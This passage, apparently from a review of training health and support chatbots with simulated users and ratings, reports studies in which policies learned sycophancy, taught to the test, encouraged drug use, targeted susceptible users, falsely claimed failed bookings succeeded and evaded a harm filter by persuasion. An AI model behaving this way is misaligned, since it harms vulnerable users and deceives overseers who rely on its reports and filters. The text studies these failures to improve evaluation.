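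The chatbot's lead over non-expert humans, whom it "surpasses" according to the paper's abstract, was about 7 percentage points, or a little over half a question per student. The groups were too small for a significance test. The students averaged between 33 and 36 out of 36 on a health literacy test, so they aren't the people who most need help with a discharge note. No group learned from the model from before reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show whether that second stage of training helped.

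### A patient who may already know the answers

The students couldn't see the note, but the simulated patient may have had access to it. Jang and colleagues say they used both the notes and GPT-4o-mini to simulate the patient, but they don't publish the patient's instructions. If the note is in its prompt, the simulated patient can pass the test however badly the chatbot explains things.

GPT-4o-mini could answer many of the questions from general medical knowledge, without the note. The instructions for writing questions suggest asking about a drug's possible side effects, which are the same for every patient who takes it. The guidelines for the real notes include a sample question on the purpose of taking benzonatate "as needed for cough," which contains the answer. They also call for one wrong option that is "bizarre, out of context," so a patient who knows nothing can often narrow the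 choices to two.

This affects what the policy learns as well as how good the scores look. GPT-4o-mini can identify chest pain after a lung transplant as dangerous without being told. If it answers that question correctly whether or not the message mentions chest pain, the policy loses no reward by leaving chest pain out. Jang and colleagues suggest that messages became shorter because unnecessary information confuses the simulated patient and lowers its score. Another possible explanation is that the policy dropped information this particular simulated patient never needed, and their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

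A language model can also understand sentences that would confuse many readers. The trained chatbot told one patient that something helps prevent infections "near-the-incised-area-so-staying-cautious-is-vital-right-now!?" It told another to avoid driving "once cleared medically speaking," which is close to the opposite of sensible advice. The school-grade formula can't detect these problems because it depends only on the length of words and sentences.

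The simulated patient is also too agreeable. In one conversation, the chatbot asked why methotrexate wasn't on the medication list, since a doctor had supposedly prescribed it before. The note never mentioned methotrexate, only methadone, which is a different drug. The patient replied that she thought she remembered stopping it because of side effects. A real patient might have said she had never heard of it, which would have revealed the mistake.

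### Teaching only what the test asks

A discharge note contains far more than ten facts, and the policy gets no reward for the ones the questions don't cover. It doesn't have access to the questions, but it can learn what GPT-4o-mini tends to ask. The instructions for writing the questions list the same six topics for every note, and GPT-4o-mini was also instructed to work the questions into the SFT conversations.

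A policy that taught patients only what the test covers would be useful if the questions covered everything they must know to stay safe. But a question such as "What was your diagnosis?" tests whether the patient can recognize a phrase. A patient who answers it correctly may still not know what to do if she wakes up breathless at night.

The simplest way to check how much the chatbot teaches is to give the simulated patient the test before the conversation as well as after it. If the patient scores 0.70 beforehand and 0.85 afterwards, the chatbot has taught half of what the patient didn't already know. Subtracting the first score from the reward wouldn't change the training much, because PPO already adjusts for how easy a case is. Dropping the questions that the patient can answer in advance would help more, since the policy could then earn reward only by teaching something new.

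Developers could also change details that nobody can guess, such as the day of an appointment or the number of tablets, and check that the patient's answers change with them. To keep information in the note from leaking into the answers, a separate model could take the test using only the transcript, with "I don't know" as an option. Like the test in which Zou and colleagues replaced every reply with "Unknown," this would measure what the conversation contributed.

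To check whether the policy is teaching to the test, nurses could write new questions after training that ask patients to apply what they have learned, such as "Your temperature is normal but your chest hurts. What do you do?" If scores rise on the usual questions but not on these, the policy is teaching to the test. With real patients, a second test a week later would show what they still remember at home.

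### How RLVER scores a mood

The second system bases its reward on how the simulated user feels. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to comfort people who talk about their problems. DeepSeek-V3, a large general-purpose model, plays the users. Each user has a detailed personality, a story about what has gone wrong, and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen or advice that will help.

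The user's mood is a number from 0 to 100. After each message from the policy, one call to DeepSeek-V3 infers the message's purpose, whether it suits the hidden intention, and what this person would think and feel about it. The same call then raises or lowers the mood by up to 10 points. A second call generates the user's reply to match the new mood. The user says thank you and leaves if the mood reaches 100, and breaks off the conversation if it falls very low. The reward is the final mood divided by 100.

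Suppose the woman with the headache were such a user and started at 50. If the policy expresses sympathy (+7), asks whether the pain came on within seconds (−2) and tells her to call an ambulance (−9), she ends at 46, for a reward of 0.46. If it expresses sympathy (+7), says that the headache sounds like stress (+8) and praises her for coping so well (+6), she ends at 71, for a reward of 0.71. These numbers are invented, but the formula allows them.

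Wang and colleagues call this reward "verifiable" because the simulator reaches each score through set reasoning steps that anyone can read. These steps help readers find errors, but the scores can't be verified like mathematical answers or diagnoses in case records, because an invented person has no real feelings to check them against. In practice, the simulated user is a model judge that also takes part in the conversation.

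### Scores, a collapse and a change of style

Wang and colleagues trained on 500 scenarios and tested on 100 others. They compared PPO with GRPO and tried requiring the policy to write out its reasoning before each message. In the table, satisfied users are those whose mood reached the maximum, and failed conversations are those that ended with a mood below 10.

| Training | Average final mood | Satisfied users | Failed conversations |
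|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 2% | 76% |
| PPO | 61.7 | 24% | 23% |
| PPO with reasoning | 79.2 | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 26% | 10% |
| GRPO with reasoning | 72.0 | 34% | 10% |

The best version came close to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from mid-2025, which scored 82.4. PPO was unstable without the reasoning step, and its score on a sample of 30 test conversations collapsed to 56.7 during training. The version that reasoned first scored 79.7 on the same sample. Policies without the step also tended to use stock phrases such as "I'm here for you."

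Training changed the policy's behavior as well as its performance. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), the original model scored well below zero and the best version reached +4.08. Praise and deeper forms of empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Its advice began to improve the user's mood instead of lowering it, so the policy seems to have learned to time advice better.

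Wang and colleagues present this as a move from shallow solutions to real empathy. That is harder to accept given their own list of hidden intentions, in which half of the 500 training users wanted advice, analysis or help to reflect on their own behavior. The policy hardly ever gives advice and still leaves most users happy, so it may have learned to use warmth to please people who wanted something else. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator may respond well to general encouragement even when it doesn't serve the user's goal.

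Wang and colleagues also built a stricter simulator that reveals less and responds well only to messages that address its goal. Policies trained on it did worse, even when the test used the same strict users. The best policy trained on the easier simulator scored 59.6 on that test, and its counterpart trained on the strict one scored 44.7. They think the strict users gave a weak model too little success to learn from, which is the same problem GRPO has when every attempt at a case fails.

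Another 66 of the 500 users (about 13%) believed that they had done nothing wrong and wanted the policy to agree. Agreeing earns the reward whether or not they were right, so sycophancy is the surest way to a high score in these training scenarios.

The same simulator supplied the training reward and the main test score, so part of the improvement may come from the policies learning what DeepSeek-V3 scores highly. Other model judges also rated the trained policies higher for insight, empathy and the quality of their suggestions, but no people took part in these comparisons.

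### Comfort and counselling

Wang and colleagues describe RLVER's users as people who look for support in ordinary conversation rather than professional counselling, so they aren't patients. The policy is told that it is chatting with a friend. Developers of earlier counselling chatbots mostly used SFT on real or generated dialogues, and Wang and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that they knew of no earlier use of reinforcement learning to make language models more empathetic.

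The reward would need changes before anyone used it to train a therapist. People treated for a phobia often have to face what frightens them and feel worse during the session in order to feel better later. A reward based on mood at the end of each conversation would teach the policy to avoid that work. It could also fail to penalize a policy that misses a crisis. If a user who has thought about suicide feels comforted, reaches a mood score of 100 and says goodbye, the reward is 1 even if the policy never asked whether she was safe.

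### Warmer models made more mistakes

Even a policy that only sounds kinder may become less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) took the chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations with people and had them rewritten in a warmer style with the same content. They then used SFT on the rewritten replies to train five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o.

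The warm models' error rates rose on all four sets of test questions, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on a test of common misconceptions, 5.2 on one about conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above these averages.

The gap depended on what else the user wrote, as the next table shows.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
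|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.8 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last row applies to a frightened patient who has already decided that it's only a tension headache. Most models reject the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack, but a warm one may treat it as an interesting idea, according to *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the later version of the study.

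Several controls suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and the resulting models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. The warm models' replies were shorter, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Simply instructing a model to be warm also produced more errors, though less consistently.

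Ibrahim and colleagues used SFT and written instructions, so their results are evidence about aiming for warmth, not about reinforcement learning. Their models adopted a warm style without any reward for users' moods. An emotion reward might do more damage, since a policy that explores freely can learn to agree with users because agreement raises its reward. It might do less if the simulated users reacted badly to false comfort.

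Wang and colleagues' results aren't enough to settle this. They report that RLVER largely preserved the model's ability in mathematics, programming and following instructions. But Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also scored about as well as before on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, with one exception, yet made more mistakes on the other questions. Because Wang and colleagues released their trained models, anyone could ask them the same medical questions, with and without a sad remark or a false belief.

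### Kindness with the right answer

Empathy is still necessary. The guidelines for clinicians that Jang and colleagues used include building a relationship and responding to emotions alongside giving information, and they describe empathy as crucial to helping patients understand. A frightened patient may not take in what she is told about her tablets, and one who feels judged may not mention that she has stopped taking them. Warmth can therefore improve the information needed for an accurate decision.

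The evidence also doesn't show that warmth has to reduce accuracy. In ResidencyRL, scores for communication and management reasoning rose together, although a Gemini model assigned both. Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer by fine-tuning them on warm replies and by instructing them to be warm, but neither method rewarded the models for staying accurate while being warm.

Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, ask whether the harm comes from empathy itself or from how developers build the training data. They rewrite the user's messages to be disagreeable and pair them with warm, calming replies, so the model practises being kind without giving in. They report that this helped in experiments on four models, but they studied resistance to harmful requests rather than medical accuracy. They also start from the finding that ordinary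 warmth training weakens this resistance, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the original models did. The findings may differ because one group used harder attacks.

A similar approach for medicine would pair frightened or mistaken patients with replies that are both warm and correct. In reinforcement learning, a developer could make the emotion score count only when the advice is right:

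R = accuracy × (0.8 + 0.2 × mood)

If accuracy is 0 or 1 and mood is between 0 and 1, telling the woman with the bleed that she is only stressed gets a reward of 0, however much better she feels. Sending her to hospital brusquely, with a mood of 0.3, gets 0.86, and doing it kindly, with a mood of 0.7, gets 0.94. Neither RLVER nor NoteAid-Chatbot uses a reward like this, and it would need a reliable check of the advice. Once every attempt at a case passes that check, their rewards differ only by mood, so any false reassurance that the check doesn't cover would raise the reward.

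## Rewarding the patient's approval

RLVER based its reward on a simulated user's mood. Companies that run chatbots can collect a rougher signal from real people, because many chat apps let users rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings are free and plentiful, and they show what pleases customers, but users may not know whether the advice was good. A patient who wants to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with him, and that rating will stay positive even if he has a stroke years later.

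### A therapy chatbot trained on ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots trained on simulated ratings would learn to manipulate people (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and repeated the experiments with Gemma-2 models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

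In their main environment, the policy plays the therapist in a chat app. Each simulated user has one of 12 problems, such as drug use, drinking, gambling or violence. The policy receives notes on the user's age, job, history and character, along with a message asking for help. It writes one reply, and the conversation ends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 76,800 of these openings, so the policy never saw the same one twice in a training run.

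A second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rater, receives a description of what the user wants and predicts the user's rating from 1 to 10. The reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability that the rater gives each one:

R = 1 · p₁ + 2 · p₂ + … + 10 · p₁₀

If the rater gives a 50% chance to a rating of 3, 30% to 4 and 20% to 5, the reward is 1.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 = 3.7.

GRPO compares several replies to the same message, but a real user rates only the reply she received. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single replies labelled good or bad. In each round, they labelled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations good and the lowest-rated sixteenth bad (ten of each for 160 conversations). The policy was trained on these conversations, then used with new users in the next round. Training continued until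 the ratings stopped rising.

Williams and colleagues measure harm by having GPT-4o-mini score each conversation from 1 to 10, and they count a conversation as harmful if its score is in the upper half of the scale. They test the version of the policy with the highest reward, since a company would probably release that one.

They also built three other environments. In one, a booking assistant's software always fails, and the policy learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In another, people ask whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking or neglecting their medication, and the policy learned to leave out the dangers. In the last, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. The original model had behaved well in most cases, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training in every environment.

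### How encouragement comes to score higher

One simulated user is a restaurant owner who has been off methamphetamine for three days. He can barely stay awake at work, has some of the drug left in his car, and asks the chatbot what to do. The rater is told that users like him want support for the harmful choice and hate replies that refuse to engage or feel scripted. The replies and ratings below are invented to show how training proceeds.

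| Reply | Rating | In the first round | Several rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him not to take it and gives a helpline number | 3.2 | Thumbs-down | Hardly ever written |
| Sympathizes with his exhaustion, then advises against it | 4.6 | No label | Thumbs-down |
| Tells him that only he knows what he needs | 5.8 | Thumbs-up | No label |
| Tells him that a small amount would be understandable | 7.4 | Hardly ever written | Thumbs-up |

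At first the policy almost never writes the last reply, so training can rarely reinforce it. But its replies vary in how firmly they discourage the patient, and the softer ones get higher ratings. KTO shifts probability from the firm replies to the softer ones. By the next round, the typical reply is softer, and the best-rated replies are softer still. The top sixteenth of replies always gets a thumbs-up, however bad the advice, so the standard for a good reply shifts with the policy.

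During training, the policy stopped discussing the negative consequences of what users wanted to do and began encouraging users to go ahead. One trained policy praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets, and advised her how to avoid being noticed.

The same process can produce good advice. If the rater is told that the user wants the chatbot to talk him out of it, firm replies get the highest ratings and training makes them more common.

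### Singling out susceptible users

In the first experiments, every user gave ratings that rewarded harm. Williams and colleagues call such users "gameable" and acknowledge that not everyone in therapy would be like this, since many people value a difficult truth. They therefore added users who wanted the chatbot to challenge them. The notes described the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

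Suppose a susceptible user rates encouragement 8 and a challenge 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and a challenge 8. The average ratings are then as follows.

| What the policy does | Half of users susceptible | 2% of users susceptible |
|---|---|---|
| Challenges everyone | 5.5 | 7.9 |
| Encourages everyone | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 8.0 | 8.0 |

A policy that can tell susceptible users from the rest always scores highest. When only 2% of users are susceptible, it scores 0.1 points higher than a policy that challenges everyone, but the policy in the experiment still learned to single out those users. It harmed them about as often as when they were a larger share of users, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice.

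A forum post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, suggests that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even if Paris appears in only a tiny fraction of its training text. Similarly, a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect plenty of harmful ratings from a group much smaller than 2%.

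Williams and colleagues gave one trained policy two versions of the restaurant owner that differed only in the notes on his character. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the policy told him to take a small hit to get through the week. When they described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family, it praised his three days without the drug and suggested exercise or meditation to stay alert.

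The policy can learn whom to target even when the notes don't mention gullibility. In another experiment, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, and the policy learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with the notes about gullibility, perhaps because a safety-trained model is more careful with someone described as gullible.

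When the notes and opening messages didn't show which users were susceptible, the policy had to find out by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users. So a policy that targets susceptible users can also harm people who never rewarded bad advice, because it mistakes them for susceptible users.

A test that averages over all users can easily miss this. If 2% of users were susceptible, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 with susceptible users. A policy that harmed all 20 would have a harm rate of only 2%, and its average rating would look excellent. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

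Standard benchmarks are even less likely to find the problem, because they don't include the cues that trigger the behavior, such as signs that the user is a patient who depends on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues tested for toxicity and sycophancy, including by checking whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one. The policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model.

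A more useful test would keep the patient's message the same and change only the background information the policy is given. In one example, adding two lines about dependence on the chatbot made a trained policy recommend methamphetamine to someone who had never tried it. But the tester has to guess which cues matter, and few would think to try favourite colours. Williams and colleagues suggest inspecting conversations like those used in training, but usually only the developer can do this.

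### Where added safety data and a filter failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety training into every round. Up to 75% of the training data came from two public datasets of better and worse replies. This slightly reduced harm in some environments but had little effect in the therapy chats.

It did improve the scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the policy had become safer. The safety data probably contained few people like the restaurant owner, so the policy could learn to behave well in general but not with him.

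They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before the policy trained on them. One version had general instructions to look for harm, and another had a long list of principles. A third rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, which was about the level in the original model's therapy replies. They also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere, and combining the methods didn't reliably help.

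In the therapy chats, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the policy learned to write them anyway. In the earlier table, a filter might remove the reply that condones a small amount of the drug, but it would still leave a thumbs-up on "only he knows what he needs" and a thumbs-down on firm advice to stay off the drug. Each label looks harmless, but together they train the policy to favor permissive replies, and it then writes replies more permissive than any it trained on.

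The researchers report in their forum post that the filter eventually rejected nearly all the therapy conversations. A developer could treat a rising rejection rate as a reason to stop training, because continuing with the few conversations that pass would hide the problem.

In the booking environment, the filter stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The policy then learned to persuade people not to book, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter often let this through, even though its instructions defined hiding an error from the user as deceptive and the user still didn't find out about the error. In a clinic, the equivalent would be a chatbot that no longer lies about sending a referral but persuades the patient that she doesn't need one.

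GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak judge, and a current model might detect this kind of persuasion. A better judge wouldn't necessarily solve the problem in therapy, where GPT-4o-mini already detected most of the harmful replies.

Having the policy write out its reasoning didn't help much either. The policy usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that methamphetamine would kill the user, and only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. The instructions had pushed the policy to keep justifying its goals, so the reasoning may not show how it chose its advice. But a developer can't assume that writing out its reasoning will lead a policy to correct itself.

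### Did the researchers build in the result?

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users and the rater, so they decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice. Their method also gives a thumbs-up to a fixed share of replies, whereas real users might dislike all of them. They acknowledge other unrealistic details, such as booking software that always fails and harmful choices that users go on to enjoy.

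But they didn't decide how the policy would respond. A safety-trained model could have kept giving safe advice in a warmer tone, or failed to tell the two groups apart. Safety data and filters might not have worked either. The experiment is therefore good evidence of what training on ratings like these can do, but not of how often real patients give them.

Williams and colleagues reply that their argument requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful advice, whether because they want validation, don't foresee the consequences or can't see what the chatbot is hiding. They also point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback. They suggest a possible link, but this doesn't establish that the training caused the harm.

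*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the experiments with GRPO and 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were susceptible. A separate judge scored how strongly each policy encouraged harm or agreed with users' politics, and the researchers compared each policy's scores between susceptible users and the rest. The table shows how this difference varied with model size.

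| Environment | Correlation between model size and targeted harm |
|---|---|
| Therapy chats | −0.84 |
| Advice about trying something harmful | +0.81 |
| Political questions | +0.72 |

Larger models did less targeted harm as therapists but more in the other two environments. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the models in the advice environment that they were therapists, the positive correlation between model size and targeted harm disappeared. The researchers suggest that larger models respond better to clear warnings, such as a therapist's role or a note that the user is vulnerable, but are also better at exploiting subtle hints that someone wants approval.

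This matters for health advice because many people ask a general chatbot about their symptoms or tablets without describing the conversation as therapy. Larger models behaved worse in the advice environment, which resembles that situation more closely.

Safety training seemed to explain why the larger models behaved better as therapists. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it did about as much harm as the smallest models that had it. Williams and colleagues had found substantial harm even with a 27-billion-parameter model, and the training algorithm may partly explain the difference. Williams and colleagues' method, KTO, picks the best-rated replies from a large batch, while Eshuijs and colleagues' version of GRPO compares five replies to the same message. If a policy writes a harmful reply 1% of the time, the chance of getting at least one is 80% in a batch of 160 replies and 5% in a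 group of five.

Longer training could still make the larger models worse. Each run included only 600 user messages, with five replies to each. In the therapy chats, a 4-billion-parameter model showed no increase in targeted harm during the first half of training, but then became more harmful by this measure than the two smallest models in its family. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that their results aren't evidence that a larger model could safely replace a human therapist.

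The researchers also checked their harm scores by rating 150 replies themselves. The judge's ratings matched theirs about as well as their own ratings matched one another, although it rated the advice as less harmful. The simulated user ratings are less reliable, because a second language model often predicted a different level of user satisfaction. The study therefore confirms that training can produce targeted harm, but it doesn't settle whether real patients would reward it.

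### What real ratings reward

Ratings from real users support part of the argument. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it could disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such disempowerment. The ratings don't show that anyone was harmed, and the paper acknowledges that people may simply want to defer to the chatbot. But the ratings suggest that approval can favor conversations that should worry a developer.

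Real ratings can also have effects that a simulation doesn't predict. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes models trained to earn "love" reactions. Users often gave these reactions at the end of a conversation, so the most heavily trained model learned to say "bye", sometimes to a user who had written only "ok". The trained models also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

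Most of those questions may have been polite offers of more help. In a consultation, however, the closing question might be whether the headache began within seconds. A policy that learned to say goodbye because grateful patients give good ratings would have learned premature closure. In the simulated ratings of Eshuijs and colleagues, by contrast, asking the user a question raised the reward in both advice environments, so a developer who relied on the simulated users wouldn't have expected the goodbyes.

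### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered a related problem with real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe. An update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

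OpenAI began releasing the new version of the model on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI says the updated model not only flattered people but also validated doubts, fueled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company lists mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior among its safety concerns. Its account doesn't quote any replies about symptoms or medication, so it doesn't show how the model answered patients or how often it gave them dangerous advice. A model that validates doubts is clearly a risk to a patient who doubts that he needs his tablets, but this is an inference from OpenAI's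 general description.

Before OpenAI released the update, its standard tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Safety tests covered some high-stakes questions about health and suicide, but they focused mainly on people deliberately trying to misuse the model. OpenAI did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong.

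Another weakness of the trial with users was that it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update also used to train the model, along with usage and users' preferences between replies. If flattery raises the training reward because people like it, it will probably raise the trial results too. The judgments of OpenAI's expert testers came closer to the kind of separate measure that Gao and his colleagues kept out of training, and these testers were the ones who noticed a problem.

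OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its later account gives an early assessment that several changes that had each looked beneficial may together have contributed. OpenAI believes that these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

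OpenAI does not go as far as saying that the thumbs-up data caused the problem, and it published no comparison of the model with and without that signal. Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, responded that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Williams and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that the data contributed to the problem, but they can't show how much it contributed in this update.

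OpenAI's account also gives no evidence that the model singled out susceptible people. The change was general enough that the company recognized it within days. If the model had flattered only a small group with recognizable traits, the average ratings and most testers' conversations might have looked normal for much longer. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch, even when the ratings are good.

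### Retraining for conversations about distress

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners from the company's network helped, for example by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. OpenAI gave the model further training but doesn't say whether it used reinforcement learning.

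The company judged replies by written guides to good and bad behavior instead of by whether users liked them. In one example, a frightened user believes aircraft are stealing his thoughts. The model tells him they can't, takes his fear seriously, offers ways to calm down and asks whether he would talk to a professional or a trusted friend. Someone who wanted the chatbot to confirm his belief might well give that reply a thumbs-down.

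The table shows the improvements OpenAI reports. The first two columns of figures give the reduction in replies that fell short of the desired behavior, and the last gives the share of replies that met it.

| Type of conversation | Live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, August to October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
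| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

The 65% to 80% reduction that OpenAI headlines comes from its own estimates of live traffic. The relevant conversations are rare and hard to detect, and the company warns that small changes in measurement can change the numbers substantially. The estimate for self-harm also covers a period in which OpenAI introduced other safeguards. OpenAI had separately announced plans to send some conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen.

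The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found smaller improvements. They compared the new model with GPT-4o, which belongs to an earlier generation, so their ratings don't isolate the effect of the October training. OpenAI also reports only relative reductions. A 39% reduction could mean that bad replies fell from 50% to about 30%, or from 5% to about 3%.

The clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. If half the replies were acceptable, random guessing would produce 50% agreement, and the chance-corrected agreement would be only about 0.42 to 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Even experts often disagree about the right reply to someone in distress, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the improvement.

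The automated results look much better. Failures fell by about 89% for severe symptoms, 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded the replies, and that OpenAI built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. Such tests can show that the new model has corrected old faults, but they are less likely to reveal new ones. The company also used its guides to teach the model and to track its progress. A model can improve on such a test by learning the guides' criteria, as with the Baichuan models on HealthBench.

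The addendum also reports a decline on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. Accuracy fell from 46% to 44%, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. Ibrahim and colleagues' results for warm models would suggest a decline, but this one is small and the two versions may have differed in other ways, so it doesn't show that more supportive replies were the cause.

OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the test conversations and recruited the clinicians, so none of these figures is an independent check. An independent check would need outside clinicians to write new conversations and grade the replies without knowing which version produced them. They could also vary the notes on the user, as Williams and colleagues did, to see whether the model still gives some people worse advice.

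That would be worthwhile even if the group at risk is tiny. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That would be about 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. These people wouldn't necessarily reward harmful advice, but a failure that affected all of them would barely change an average rating.

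### Using approval without simply maximizing it

Patients' ratings can still be useful, since a thumbs-down may show that a chatbot ignored a question or misunderstood the patient. But it is hard to use this information without also rewarding flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* suggests counting approval only when a separate helpfulness score is high, instead of adding the two scores.

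Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.4 for helpfulness and 0.9 for approval, while an honest one scores 0.8 and 0.3. If the reward is the average of the two scores, the flattering reply gets 0.65 and the honest one gets 0.55. If approval counts only when helpfulness is at least 0.7, the flattering reply gets no credit for approval. But among the replies that meet this threshold, the policy still gets a higher reward for pleasing the patient. The therapy experiment showed that a filter can leave the same kind of incentive in place, and that a policy can learn harmful behavior from it.

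Developers can also wait longer before measuring success. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes training a well-being chatbot on a combination of longer-term user behaviors. This combination gives weight to signs of therapeutic progress, so that a user's return to the app isn't rewarded on its own. The researchers screened for reward hacking before release and planned to stop the experiment if distress or complaints rose.

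They acknowledge that a company could use the same method just to keep people engaged. A longer period gives bad advice more time to show its effects, but someone who has become dependent on a chatbot will also keep coming back. The restaurant owner might return every day for months, and only measuring whether he was still using methamphetamine would show whether the conversations had helped him.

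## From simulated patients to real people

A policy's success with simulated patients is useful only if it carries over to real people. Two studies published in 2026 tested chatbots with people and got very different results. At a clinic in Boston, Google's research system AMIE interviewed patients before their appointments, and the conversations went well. In an Oxford University trial, people who used chatbots did no better than people who looked things up themselves.

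### How AMIE learned from its own conversations

There were too few real medical conversations to train AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), so its developers had the model generate more. Zbruc's *Google AI має кращий лікарський такт і ставить кращі діагнози, ніж лікарі*, a Ukrainian account of *Nature*'s news coverage, describes the method. The developers first fine-tuned a language model on existing data, such as health records and transcribed consultations. The model then played a patient with a particular illness, a doctor trying to diagnose it, and a critic who told the doctor how to improve. The criticism led to better conversations, which became new training material.

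Researchers call this self-play. Liévin and colleagues classify it as supervised fine-tuning, because the model imitates the improved conversations and has no score to maximize. If the doctor didn't ask the headache patient how the pain began, the critic could point this out, and the next version of the conversation would include the question. But the same model plays all three parts, so the critic won't catch a missing question if the model hasn't learned that it matters.

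The developers tested this first AMIE with 20 actors trained to play patients, who consulted both AMIE and 20 primary care doctors by text chat. Across 149 scenarios in six specialties, AMIE's diagnoses were at least as accurate as the doctors', and its conversations scored higher on 24 of 26 qualities. The doctors weren't used to consulting by text, which probably lowered their scores.

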